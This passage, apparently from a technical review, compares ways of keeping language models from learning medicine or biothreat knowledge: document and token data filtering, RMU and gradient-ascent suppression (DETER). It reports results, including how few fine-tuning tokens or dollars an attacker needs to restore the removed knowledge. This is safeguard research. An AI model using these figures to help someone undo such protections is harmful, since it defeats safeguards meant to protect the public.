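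With BECON, the model could still learn from a dataset of maths problems when harmful examples were mixed in. Its accuracy on the problems stayed between 15.1 and 16.1 per cent as the share of harmful examples rose from zero to a quarter. But maths problems are very different from harmful requests, so the model could learn one and resist the other. The harmful and harmless material is not separate when a company trains a model to explain why abusive messages break its rules, because each example contains both the abuse and the harmless task.

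BECON would probably slow the model's learning for such a user, who may be able to compensate with more computing time. With SDD, the user might lose much of the model's general ability. Chen and colleagues tested harmless training only on general conversations, so we don't know how closely a user's data would have to resemble harmful data to trigger this collapse.

Li and colleagues suggested that companies that keep a model on their own servers could give approved users, such as virology researchers, access to the original version. A developer who publishes a hardened model could also host the unhardened one for these researchers, but they would then depend on the developer's servers for the work that the published weights no longer support.

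## Filtering medicine or biothreat text out of the training data

A developer can leave the target text out of pretraining, which researchers call data filtering, instead of hardening a finished model. Any resistance to later learning comes from how much an attacker has to teach the model, because filtering does not deliberately slow that learning. Filtering also does not overwrite anything the model has learned about other subjects, so if a filtered model is worse at biology, the cause must be the text that was filtered out.

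### Whole documents or single tokens

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep models from learning medicine while still letting them learn biology. They used medicine as a substitute for dangerous abilities because their models were too small to have any worth measuring. They counted symptoms, treatments, human physiology, virology, immunology and medical genetics as medicine, and kept non-medical biochemistry and genetics, animal behaviour and public health. They trained on text from FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages.

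In document filtering, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) scores every document, and the developer discards those that score above a threshold. Token filtering works within documents, and Rathi and Radford tried two versions. Loss masking leaves medical tokens in the text but skips them when calculating the loss. The model can still read "catheter" as context for the words that follow, but it isn't trained to predict it. This keeps the text coherent but may let the model learn something about medical words from reading them. Removal also skips medical tokens in the loss, but replaces each one with a placeholder so the model never sees it, which leaves gaps in the text.

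The choice matters because most documents mix medical and non-medical text. Only about 23 per cent of the documents contained no medical tokens, and 37 per cent were more than a tenth medical. The document classifier flagged 18 per cent of documents, but only half of the tokens in those were medical, so document filtering removed about one non-medical token for every medical one. It also left medical passages in the documents it kept. Lowering the threshold to catch those passages removes more non-medical text per medical token. Discarding a document that is 15 per cent medical, for example, removes 85 non-medical tokens for every 15 medical ones.

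Rathi and Radford compared token filtering with document filtering on models with 521 million parameters, using thresholds that removed between 3 and 50 per cent of all tokens. For the same loss on medical text, token filtering consistently gave a lower loss on biology text.

### How the tokens got their labels

People can label whole documents fairly easily, but no large collection of text had every token labelled as medical or non-medical. Rathi and Radford made one with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents another model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features correspond to recognisable topics. They took an existing autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model, and had one language model describe each feature and another pick out the medical ones. After they discarded features with unreliable descriptions,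 600 remained.

They labelled a token as medical if it activated at least two of these features at four or more standard deviations above the average. They then labelled any token next to a medical one if it activated even one of the features, and repeated this step until no labels changed. The second rule let them label whole phrases such as "insert the catheter" rather than only the last word.

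Running a nine-billion-parameter model over the entire training collection would have taken too much compute, so the researchers labelled a sample and used it to train a much smaller classifier. The classifier is built on two language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left. It needs the words on both sides because "virus" can be a medical term or a computer security term, depending on context.

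Two numbers describe a classifier's mistakes. Precision is the share of flagged items that really belong to the target, and recall is the share of target items that the classifier flags. Low precision means lost harmless text, and low recall means target text left in. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The token classifier scored 0.894 on web pages and the document classifier scored 0.941, though the scores are not strictly comparable because the labels came from different sources. Document filtering harmed biology more even though its classifier was at least as good at its own task, so much of the harm must have come from discarding whole documents.

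### What the models lost

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using each kind of filtering and none. They measured loss on medical papers, biology papers, and general academic papers in fields such as physics and philosophy. They also tested the largest models with multiple-choice exams and open-ended questions.

On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to guessing. Token filtering slightly lowered the score on MMLU's biology questions and had no effect on other sciences or on non-scientific subjects. The document-filtered model scored about as well on all of these subjects, but it also had more medical knowledge than the token-filtered models. Unlike the experiment with 521 million parameters, this one did not compare the methods at equal medical ability.

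The open questions came from a collection of common health searches. Token-filtered models answered correctly roughly a tenth to a twentieth as often as the unfiltered model. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the model trained with loss masking gave bullying and social media as causes. The document-filtered model wrongly named Salmonella as a cause, but its answer was at least about food poisoning. On general instructions with no medical content, all the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one.

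### The compute slowdown

It is hard to judge from a loss alone how much ability a model lacks. Rathi and Radford converted the loss into an amount of computing, in three steps:

1. Train unfiltered models of several sizes and plot their loss on medical text against the computing each one used, with both axes on a logarithmic scale.
2. Take a filtered model that used an amount of computing C and find its medical loss.
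3. Read off the plot the amount C_b with which an unfiltered model would reach the same loss.

The slowdown is C / C_b, though the paper's appendix inverts this fraction. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was more than 7,000 for token removal and about 30 for document filtering. The model trained with token removal was as poor at predicting medical text as an ordinary model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute.

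Such large figures follow partly from the shape of the curve. The loss of an unfiltered model falls roughly as a power of computing, C^(−α), where α is a small number. It follows that

slowdown = (filtered loss / unfiltered loss)^(1/α)

where both models used the same amount of computing. Suppose α is 0.1. A loss that is 10 per cent higher then means a slowdown of 1.1^10, or about 2.6, and a doubled loss means 2^10, or 1,024. The same conversion can reveal collateral damage, since a small rise in the loss on biology text could mean that filtering had wasted half of the computing spent on learning biology.

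The 7,000-fold figure is also less certain than the 30-fold one. If the amount of training text grew in proportion to model size, as is usual in such experiments, the largest unfiltered model used only about 900 times as much compute as the smallest. The 7,000-fold figure would then require extrapolating the curve well beyond the models that Rathi and Radford trained.

Both kinds of filtering caused a larger slowdown in larger models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend for data filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, while the gap on retained subjects stayed small. They suggested that a small model improves on any subject mainly by learning how language works in general, which it can do from the remaining text. On this account, a larger model has already learned that, so more of its further progress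 depends on text about the subject itself.

### What an attacker needs

The 7,000-fold slowdown compares training runs that start from scratch. An attacker starts from a model that already knows English and much of biology, so doesn't necessarily need 7,000 times as much computing. Glarou and Jaggi filtered medicine out of the training text of a model with about a billion parameters. The model caught up with an unfiltered one after fine-tuning on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, about 0.0005 per cent of the amount of text used in its pretraining.

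Rathi and Radford compared filtering with RMU, which scrambles a finished model's activations on target text. They fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it matched the unfiltered model, using the learning rate that needed the fewest steps. At 1.8 billion parameters, this took 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after RMU, 3 times as many after loss masking and 13 times as many after token removal.

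The RMU model's loss on medicine was initially about three times that of the model trained with token removal, but most of the difference disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning. A test given before fine-tuning would therefore have ranked the methods in the wrong order. Larger filtered models were further behind on medicine, but attackers could undo the filtering with a smaller share of the original training compute. That share also fell with model size for the other defences, and it fell fastest for RMU.

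All of this fine-tuning used medical text, so Rathi and Radford did not test whether filtered models learn new biology at a normal pace. There is no obvious reason they would learn it slowly, because nothing has distorted their weights, but they would lack any medical knowledge that makes biology easier to learn.

### Refusing the wrong questions

A developer may want a filtered model to decline medical questions instead of answering them with nonsense about bullying. To see whether it can learn this, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds.

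The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions, which is a large loss of harmless ability that biology and general-knowledge exams would not detect.

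That result depends partly on the form of the refusal. When the models learned to produce a single refusal token instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model rarely refused ordinary questions.

Rathi and Radford think a filtered model learns to refuse by telling the kind of text it was trained on from the kind it wasn't. They found that models trained with token filtering could tell medical text from other text about as well as an unfiltered model, but were much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer who filtered out both subjects would therefore struggle to make the model refuse questions about one while answering questions about the other.

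### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) had earlier tried document filtering on larger models and a more dangerous subject, biological threats. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with more scientific papers and instructions in a final phase of 50 billion tokens. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so shorter training could not explain any loss of ability in the filtered models.

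The simplest filter was a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, such as "filoviruses" and "viral assembly". It discarded any document that contained two or more of them. This removed 8.42 per cent of documents in the main phase and 9.36 per cent in the final phase. A less strict version discarded these documents only if a classifier also flagged them, which reduced the share removed in the final phase to 4.96 per cent.

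O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge of biological threats with the WMDP questions but found that many of them were easy to guess. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent. They therefore dropped the questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, the model rated each answer without seeing the other options.

| Filter in the main phase | Filter in the final phase | Biothreat questions, options shown | Biothreat questions, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
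|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

Guessing would give 25 per cent on the biothreat questions, so with the options hidden, filtering removed almost all the knowledge these questions measure. The blocklist alone lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points. Adding the classifier in the final phase recovered nearly all of that loss and had little effect on the biothreat scores, which would be expected if the blocklist had lowered the MMLU score by discarding harmless text.

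But the differences are small, and each row describes a single training run. Adding the classifier in both phases spared even more harmless text, yet MMLU came out a point below the full score. On LAMBADA, one of the four general tests, the model must predict the last word of a passage. One filtered model's score rose by 7 points on this test, although removing biology papers should not help with that task. Scores evidently vary between training runs by more than the effect being measured.

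To check for damage to nearby knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues combined MMLU's high-school and college biology exams into one score, separate from the other subjects. They left out virology and medical genetics because those overlap with what the filter was meant to remove. They described the effects on general ability as minor and saw no net loss outside biology. The two biology exams together have only about 450 questions, so a real drop of 2 points would be hard to tell from chance.

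The filtered models resisted tampering far better than models with defences added after training. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens from papers about biological threats, and the filtered ones did better in all but one of the tampering tests. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not bring back the missing knowledge, although it quickly undid a defence called circuit breaking, which scrambles activations much as RMU does. Users could therefore adapt a filtered model for harmless purposes without accidentally removing its protection.

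The protection is modest in financial terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimated in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that an attacker could repeat the 10,000 steps for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues expect obtaining suitable text to be the greater obstacle. The papers and questions they used cost more than $200,000 to assemble, and truly hazardous material may be harder to collect.

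### Anthropic's filter for weapons text

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, described a similar experiment at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data and replaced them with other documents to keep the dataset the same size. They then trained a medium-sized model on the filtered dataset.

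Accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Since guessing gives 25 per cent, the filter removed a third of the model's margin over guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

Filtering caused no significant drop in general knowledge, mathematics, code, prose, or high-school and college chemistry and biology. This is encouraging, but filtering also had only a small effect on the target. The unfiltered model scored less than 9 points above guessing, and the filtered model kept most of that margin.

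Chen and colleagues could control how much text they removed by adjusting the classifier's threshold. Filtering too aggressively mainly hurt the model in chemistry and biology, the subjects closest to the target. They did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the lost knowledge.

They also found that a classifier's test score is a poor predictor of how well it works as a filter. Their most accurate classifier, a large language model with written instructions, scored an F1 of 0.96 on artificial documents, and a small fine-tuned model scored 0.94. But when they used the large model to double-check the small one's decisions, filtering slightly raised the trained model's score on weapons questions instead of lowering it, probably because real web pages differed too much from the artificial documents.

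### Harmless text removed by mistake

A filter can damage a model's knowledge of biology by discarding text unrelated to biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues published samples of text that even their gentler filter removed, including a news report on oil prices during the Covid-19 pandemic, an article about a cancelled basketball tournament and a programmer's question about making software harder to reverse-engineer.

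Such mistakes were common. The blocklist caught 98 per cent of target documents, but its precision was only 58 per cent on scientific papers and 44 per cent when the test also included web pages. Precision was probably lower on the actual training data, because more than a third of the documents in that test concerned the target, a far higher share than in ordinary web text. O'Brien and colleagues also tried a filter that discarded a flagged document only if the classifier rated it more likely than not to concern the target. It removed 0.94 per cent of documents in the main phase, about a ninth of what the blocklist removed. If those ratings are roughly right, about eight of every nine documents that the blocklist discarded were harmless.

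Rathi and Radford provide the clearest evidence that these mistakes matter. They compared six token classifiers of increasing accuracy, each set to filter out exactly 20 per cent of tokens. Filtering with the more accurate classifiers generally produced models with a better combination of high medical loss and low loss on other text.

Developers tolerate low precision because a model can learn the forbidden subjects from target text that the filter misses. Roland and colleagues removed half of their labels, which left unlabelled text on virology, cybersecurity and two other subjects in the training data. The filtered models were as good at those subjects as an ordinary model trained with 85 per cent of the compute. A cautious developer will lower the filtering threshold to avoid this, and so lose more harmless text.

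Rathi and Radford argue that developers of large models can filter aggressively, by setting a low threshold for removing text. An aggressive filter removes nearly all of the target text but leaves some text on every other subject, and a large enough model can learn those subjects from what remains. In their experiments, which used models of up to 521 million parameters, the most aggressive filters still made models worse at everything.

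### Harmless knowledge that only the target text taught

Even with a perfect classifier, filtering would do some damage if the removed text also contains information needed to learn the retained subjects. For example, a paper on how a virus enters cells also explains a good deal about cell membranes. If no other text in the training data explains them equally well, correctly removing the paper also deprives the model of useful information about ordinary biology.

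The slight drop in biology scores that Rathi and Radford found could be due to classifier errors or to the choice of exam questions. Their classifier disagreed with its own training labels on about 11 per cent of tokens, and such errors are most likely near the border between medicine and biology. But their definition of medicine also included human physiology and immunology, which biology exams cover, so some of the questions may have tested knowledge they meant to remove. The model's loss on biology papers is a cleaner measure of collateral damage, because they removed the medical passages from those papers before testing.

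Maiwald and colleagues trained protein language models, which predict the building blocks of proteins the way ordinary language models predict words, on data with all viral proteins filtered out. Mistaken removals should be rare in this case, because the filter used a public catalogue that records the organism each protein comes from. In a model with 650 million parameters, filtering raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.36 to 0.44. The loss on other proteins changed by no more than 0.008 at any model size from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

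Training on viral proteins evidently gave the models almost no help with other proteins, so removing them from the data did almost no harm. However, the average covers 3,000 proteins of all kinds, so it could hide a larger loss on the few that closely resemble viral ones.

Putting the knowledge back did more harm than leaving it out. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered model on viral proteins until it matched the unfiltered model on them, its loss on other proteins rose by 0.011 to 0.026. A vaccine laboratory that fine-tuned the filtered model because it needed a model of viral proteins would face the same side effect. Fine-tuning the largest model in this way cost about 80 dollars.

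Medical and biological texts probably have more in common than viral and non-viral proteins do. Casper and colleagues still list as an open question whether filtering one domain has substantial unintended effects on abilities in another. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* also acknowledges that some knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

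One way to limit both kinds of loss is to filter text by its effect on the model instead of its topic. *Bergson* (2026) presents software that estimates how much each training token contributed to a particular ability. In a test on biosecurity questions, filtering out the tokens with the largest estimated contribution raised the model's loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for tokens chosen at random. A filter of this kind could spare medical passages that teach nothing dangerous. However, random selection is a weak baseline, and the test did not compare the filter with a topic classifier or measure its effect on the model's knowledge of biology.

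Training a third model on the filtered text plus everything the filter removed by mistake would separate the two sources of loss. If this model still did worse at biology than an unfiltered one, the remaining gap would come from removing the target text, and a better classifier could not close it.

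## Training against medical text throughout pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi's method, DETER, combines filtering medical text out of the pretraining data with deliberate suppression. At regular intervals during pretraining, it trains the model to get worse at predicting the most strongly medical documents that the filter removed.

### One uphill step in every fifty

Glarou and Jaggi targeted medicine and used biology as the adjacent domain, as in Rathi and Radford's filtering experiments. The training text was again FineWeb-Edu. They ranked the documents by medical content with a classifier and removed the highest-ranked ones until they had taken out 20 per cent of all tokens. This removed 99 per cent of the medical documents, but only 45 per cent of the removed documents were medical. For suppression they used only the top 5 per cent of tokens, in which 94 per cent of documents were medical.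 A stricter cut made sense because suppression trains the model against everything in the set.

Pretraining then repeats three steps:

1. At every 50th step, the program draws a batch of medical documents, computes the gradient of the loss on them and moves the weights uphill, so that the loss rises. The learning rate for this step is five times the normal one.
2. The program draws a batch of filtered text and takes an ordinary training step.
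3. It continues with ordinary steps until the next 50th step.

The extra steps add about 2 per cent to the computing cost of pretraining.

Researchers call this uphill training gradient ascent, and it has worked poorly on finished models. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that it soon reduced a finished model's general ability to zero and turned its answers into gibberish. The loss has no upper limit, and the gradient need not shrink as the model gets worse, so each step can do as much damage as the last. DETER follows each uphill step with 50 ordinary steps, which can repair damage to other subjects.

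Timing made a large difference to resistance. Glarou and Jaggi also applied gradient ascent to a finished model with 521 million parameters, adding a term to preserve its predictions on general text. An attacker then needed at most 6 per cent more medical text than after filtering alone, compared with 13.5 times as much with DETER.

In models with 113 million parameters, they compared gradient ascent with six other ways of suppressing medical text. One stopped lowering a token's probability once it fell below chance, and another trained the model to give all tokens equal probability. Gradient ascent gave the most resistance for a given rise in general loss. By contrast, Tamirisa and colleagues had found that raising entropy worked better than raising the loss when they hardened a finished model.

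### How much medical text an attacker needs

Glarou and Jaggi trained models with 113, 224, 521 and 1,030 million parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They compared DETER with filtering alone, with token filtering, and with RMU applied to the finished filtered model. RMU used as many medical tokens as DETER did. They weakened DETER for the largest model to keep general performance comparable across sizes, taking uphill steps at three times the normal learning rate instead of five times. Token filtering removed 20 per cent of tokens for the largest model and 15 per cent for the others.

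The attacker fine-tuned each model on medical papers from the PubMed archive until its loss on other PubMed papers matched that of an unfiltered model. The table shows how many tokens this took, in millions, at the fastest learning rate found for each model.

| Method | 113M | 224M | 521M | 1,030M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering alone | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
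| Filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| DETER | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, DETER multiplied the attacker's work by about 20 compared with filtering alone. But Glarou and Jaggi caution that the attack still needed only 2.09 million tokens, or 0.010 per cent of the number used in pretraining. At 40,960 tokens per step, the attack took about 51 steps, compared with two or three after filtering alone. The factor of 20 is imprecise because the step count after filtering alone is so small. The factor would be 17 if that count were exactly three and about 26 if it were two.

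DETER's resistance rose more than fivefold from the smallest model to the largest, while the resistance of filtering alone and of RMU fell slightly. But the larger models also trained for longer, so the smallest received about 140 suppression steps and the largest about 1,260.

DETER compares less favourably with token filtering on medical exams. Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on the largest models until they had been trained on 0.08 per cent as much text as in pretraining, or 16 million tokens at the largest size. The DETER models still did worse on medical exam questions than the models with filtering alone, but no worse than those with token filtering.

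### Damage to biology answers

Glarou and Jaggi measured knowledge by giving the models exam questions without the answer options and calculating the loss on the text of the correct answer, which they called the task loss. This loss can reveal differences between small models whose multiple-choice scores would all be close to guessing. The biology questions came from MMLU's high-school and college exams.

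When this loss rises by 1, the probability the model gives each token of the correct answer falls, on average, to a little over a third of what it was. The table shows rises relative to an unfiltered model of the same size. The last column is the medical rise divided by the biology rise.

| Size | Method | Rise in biology task loss | Rise in medical task loss | Medical ÷ biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
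| 113M | Filtering alone | 0.49 | 1.39 | 2.8 |
| 113M | Token filtering | 0.80 | 2.39 | 3.0 |
| 113M | Filtering, then RMU | 0.96 | 3.54 | 3.7 |
| 113M | DETER | 1.01 | 3.94 | 3.9 |
| 224M | Filtering alone | 0.30 | 1.24 | 4.1 |
| 224M | Token filtering | 0.61 | 2.47 | 4.0 |
| 224M | Filtering, then RMU | 0.78 | 3.61 | 4.6 |
| 224M | DETER | 0.73 | 4.19 | 5.7 |
| 521M | Filtering alone | 0.40 | 1.37 | 3.4 |
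| 521M | Token filtering | 0.72 | 2.61 | 3.6 |
| 521M | Filtering, then RMU | 1.01 | 5.10 | 5.0 |
| 521M | DETER | 0.70 | 4.79 | 6.8 |
| 1,030M | Filtering alone | 0.44 | 1.27 | 2.9 |
| 1,030M | Token filtering | 1.01 | 3.04 | 3.0 |
| 1,030M | Filtering, then RMU | 1.13 | 4.69 | 4.2 |
| 1,030M | DETER | 0.59 | 4.09 | 6.9 |

In the smallest model, DETER did more damage to biology than any other method. In the largest, it did much less damage than token filtering or RMU and gave far more resistance. On questions outside medicine and biology, no method raised the loss by more than 0.18 at any size.

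DETER's biology damage fell from 1.01 to 0.59 as the models grew, but the later drops are weak evidence of a trend. The last drop, from 0.70 to 0.59, coincided with the weaker setting. The drop from 0.73 to 0.70 is too small to rely on, since Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once. These figures are averages over four points near the end of pretraining, and at the final point alone the damage rose slightly, from 0.76 in the 224-million-parameter model to 0.80 in the 521-million-parameter model. Only the drop between the two smallest models, from 1.01 to 0.73, is large and free of these problems.

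DETER has the highest ratio of medical to biology damage at every model size, which is evidence that its damage is specific, but not that the damage is hard to undo. At 521 million parameters, RMU did more medical damage than DETER and had a fairly high ratio of 5.0, but the attacker undid the damage with 0.16 million tokens.

Since DETER includes filtering, subtracting the damage from filtering alone gives an estimate of what suppression added.

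| Size | Biology damage added by suppression | Medical damage added by suppression | Medical ÷ biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113M | 0.52 | 2.55 | 4.9 |
| 224M | 0.43 | 2.95 | 6.9 |
| 521M | 0.30 | 3.42 | 11.4 |
| 1,030M | 0.15 | 2.82 | 18.8 |

The ratio of 18.8 is sensitive to small changes in the added biology damage. It would fall to about 11 if that damage were 0.25 instead of 0.15, and the choice of checkpoint alone changed the 521-million-parameter model's result by the same 0.10. The subtraction suggests that filtering accounts for 0.44 of the 0.59 biology damage in the largest model, or about three-quarters. More than half of the documents the filter removed were not medical, so a more precise filter might reduce the damage to biology more than weaker suppression would.

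### Biology papers give a different answer

Glarou and Jaggi also measured loss on abstracts from bioRxiv, a website where biologists post papers. In the smallest DETER model, loss rose 1.11 times as much on bioRxiv as on PubMed. By this measure, the method damaged biology slightly more than medicine, although on the exam questions it had damaged medicine nearly four times as much as biology.

The same disagreement appears with filtering alone, which doesn't train against any text. In the smallest model, filtering raised loss 1.29 times as much on bioRxiv as on PubMed, but raised task loss 2.8 times as much on medical exams as on biology exams. The disagreement must therefore come largely from the tests.

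Exam answers are short and depend on particular facts, and educational web pages cover high-school and college biology well. But the loss on an abstract is averaged over every token, including technical vocabulary and the stock phrases of research writing. Biology and medical papers share much of this language, and a filter that removes a fifth of all text to catch medicine probably removes many of the web pages that use it. A student with biology questions would notice the damage that exams measure, while a laboratory that wants a model to read its papers would care more about loss on running text.

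On running text, the suppression was more selective in a larger model. In a 224-million-parameter model trained with AdamW, a different training algorithm from the one in the main experiments, medical loss rose by 8.11 and biology loss by 2.02. In a 113-million-parameter model also trained with AdamW, both losses rose by 0.75. The damage to biology was therefore greater in the larger model, but the damage to medicine increased much more. The larger model also used a stronger suppression setting, so its size may not be the cause.

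Very large rises in medical loss are also hard to interpret as lost knowledge. A model that guesses at random among 100,000 tokens, roughly the vocabulary that Rathi and Radford used, has a loss of about 11.5. At 521 million parameters, DETER raised the loss on PubMed to 11.10 above the unfiltered model's. If its vocabulary was about that size, the model predicted medical text worse than random guessing would. Gradient ascent can keep lowering the probability of the right word long after the model stops being useful on the subject, and each further reduction improves the ratio.

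### Separate records for learning and suppression

The damage to biology depended heavily on how the training program handled past gradients. The optimiser is the part of the program that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Because the gradient from a single batch is noisy, most optimisers follow a running average of recent gradients, called momentum. A typical rule is

new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × latest gradient

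AdamW keeps momentum and an average of each weight's squared gradients, and it takes smaller steps for weights whose gradients have been large. Muon, which Glarou and Jaggi used for most weights in their main experiments, keeps only momentum.

If ordinary training and suppression share one running average of gradients, each affects the other's steps. Under the rule above, a suppression gradient keeps 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰) of its original weight after ten steps, so ordinary steps continue to push against medical text. The suppression step itself mostly follows gradients from ordinary text.

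In *DualOptim*, Zhong, Luo and Liu (2025) proposed keeping separate averages for forgetting and retaining when a developer makes a finished model unlearn something. They proved that this reduces the largest possible random variation in the weights, assuming that the two kinds of gradient are almost uncorrelated. DETER's main models also keep separate averages, and Glarou and Jaggi tested the effect of sharing them.

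| Model | Optimiser records | Rise in general loss | Rise in biology loss | Rise in medical loss | Attacker's tokens relative to filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon, 113M | Separate | −0.02 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 1.66× |
| Muon, 113M | Shared | −0.01 | 25.60 | 10.99 | 1.62× |
| AdamW, 113M | Separate | 0.07 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.93× |
| AdamW, 113M | Shared | 0.05 | 14.13 | 13.83 | 1.79× |
| AdamW, 224M | Separate | 0.09 | 2.02 | 8.11 | 3.35× |
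| AdamW, 224M | Shared | 0.09 | 54.10 | 25.23 | 2.47× |

With Muon, sharing the records increased the biology damage from 0.57 to 25.60 but hardly changed the general loss, so a developer who checked only the general loss would have had no reason to prefer either model. Sharing also raised the medical loss, which made medicine look far more suppressed, but nearly all of that increase disappeared in the first few steps of the attack. The attacker needed no more text than with separate records.

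General loss probably did not reflect the damage because Glarou and Jaggi measured it only on documents that their filter would have kept. The model takes ordinary training steps on such text throughout pretraining, and those steps repair any harm that suppression does there. Biology abstracts are more like the text the filter removed. The model gets little ordinary training on similar text, so damage to its performance on these abstracts can accumulate.

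Separate records have helped less elsewhere. *DualOptim+* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that full separation brought only marginal gains when finished language models unlearned material. The averages for forgetting and retaining were nearly at right angles, so the two objectives did not always conflict, and the paper proposes keeping one shared average with a separate correction for each objective. Separate records may have helped more in DETER because suppression steps are so rare. A shared record there consists almost entirely of gradients from ordinary text, which is a poor guide to the size and direction of a suppression step.

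### When to begin

Glarou and Jaggi took the design of their next experiment from *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). Sam and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and began adding safety material, such as examples of refusals, after 0, 20 or 60 per cent of pretraining. The best starting point depended on how they generated the model's answers. With ordinary sampling, models were often safest when the material was introduced at 20 or 60 per cent, but starting at 0 per cent worked best with a search procedure that discards text likely to turn harmful.

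In the DETER version, the filter was in place throughout and only the suppression began later. Glarou and Jaggi kept the number of suppression steps constant by spacing them more closely, and adjusted their strength to keep general loss about the same.

| Size | Suppression begins at | Rise in biology task loss | Attacker's tokens relative to filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113M | 0% | 1.01 | 3.05× |
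| 113M | 20% | 0.90 | 3.01× |
| 113M | 60% | 1.18 | 3.67× |
| 224M | 0% | 0.73 | 4.07× |
| 224M | 20% | 0.72 | 6.11× |
| 224M | 60% | 0.96 | 6.78× |
| 521M | 0% | 0.70 | 13.53× |
| 521M | 60% | 1.02 | 16.01× |

Starting suppression 60 per cent of the way through pretraining gave the most resistance at every model size, but also did the most damage to biology. The closer spacing of the suppression steps does not explain the extra resistance, because the smallest model reached only 2.77 times the resistance of filtering when closely spaced suppression ran from the start. At 224 million parameters, starting at 20 per cent was clearly the best choice. It gave 50 per cent more resistance than starting at 0 per cent and did no more damage to biology. Glarou and Jaggi did not test a 20 per cent start at 521 million parameters.

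They concluded that an early start becomes more attractive as models grow. The biology results support this, because the extra damage from waiting until 60 per cent rose with model size, from 0.17 to 0.23 to 0.32. The resistance results are less regular. Models that began suppression at the start had 83, 60 and 85 per cent of the resistance of those that began at 60 per cent.

Glarou and Jaggi suggest that early in pretraining, a model has not yet formed distinct representations for medicine and for the subjects it should keep. Gradient ascent at that stage would disrupt features shared by many subjects. A larger model might form distinct representations sooner, so suppression could start earlier without this harm.

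This conjecture fits the lower resistance of models whose suppression began early, but not the damage to biology. If early suppression disrupted shared features, the damage to biology should be greatest when suppression begins at the start of pretraining, but at all three model sizes it was greater when suppression began 60 per cent of the way through. One possible reason is that a model has more time to repair early damage. Glarou and Jaggi did not examine the representations, and list doing so as future work.

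They also varied the strength of suppression in models where it began at 60 per cent. As suppression became stronger, resistance initially increased with little rise in general loss. Resistance then levelled off while general loss kept rising. Larger models reached higher resistance before it levelled off.

### Suppressing whole documents or only medical words

Suppressing a whole document also trains the model against the ordinary words in that document. Glarou and Jaggi therefore tried applying the uphill step only to medical tokens in the 113-million-parameter model. One version applied it to every token a classifier labelled medical, and a stricter one only to the 20 per cent with the highest medical scores.

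With one of these versions, the attacker needed 2.43 times as much text as after filtering alone, and with the other, 2.94 times as much. The figure was 3.05 when whole documents were the target. The less resistant version lowered the ratio of biology damage to medical damage on running text from 1.11 to 1.04. The ratio was 1.12 in the more resistant version, so choosing tokens did not make the damage more specific there.

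Token-level selection had a clearer benefit in Rathi and Radford's filtering experiments, where many documents mixed medical and other text. The documents in DETER's suppression set are mostly medical, and the classifier labelled about 73 per cent of the tokens in a similar sample as medical. A longer training run might need a broader suppression set with more mixed documents, and Glarou and Jaggi expect that token-level selection could be more useful in that case.

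### Learning biology afterwards

Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned only on medical papers, so they did not test how quickly a suppressed model learns biology. They did record what happened to the models' biology answers during the attack. The results below are for the 521-million-parameter models, at the point where each one matched the unfiltered model on PubMed.

| Method | Medical tokens used | Rise in biology task loss before attack | Rise in biology task loss after attack |
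|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering alone | 0.12 million | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| Token filtering | 0.18 million | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Filtering, then RMU | 0.16 million | 1.12 | 0.67 |
| DETER | 1.58 million | 0.80 | 1.18 |

Much of RMU's damage to biology disappeared along with its damage to medicine, so that part of the damage was evidently shallow. The DETER model got worse at biology as it learned medicine. This may be a side effect of training only on medical papers, since the models with filtering alone and with token filtering also got worse. The DETER model trained on about ten times as much of this text as they did.

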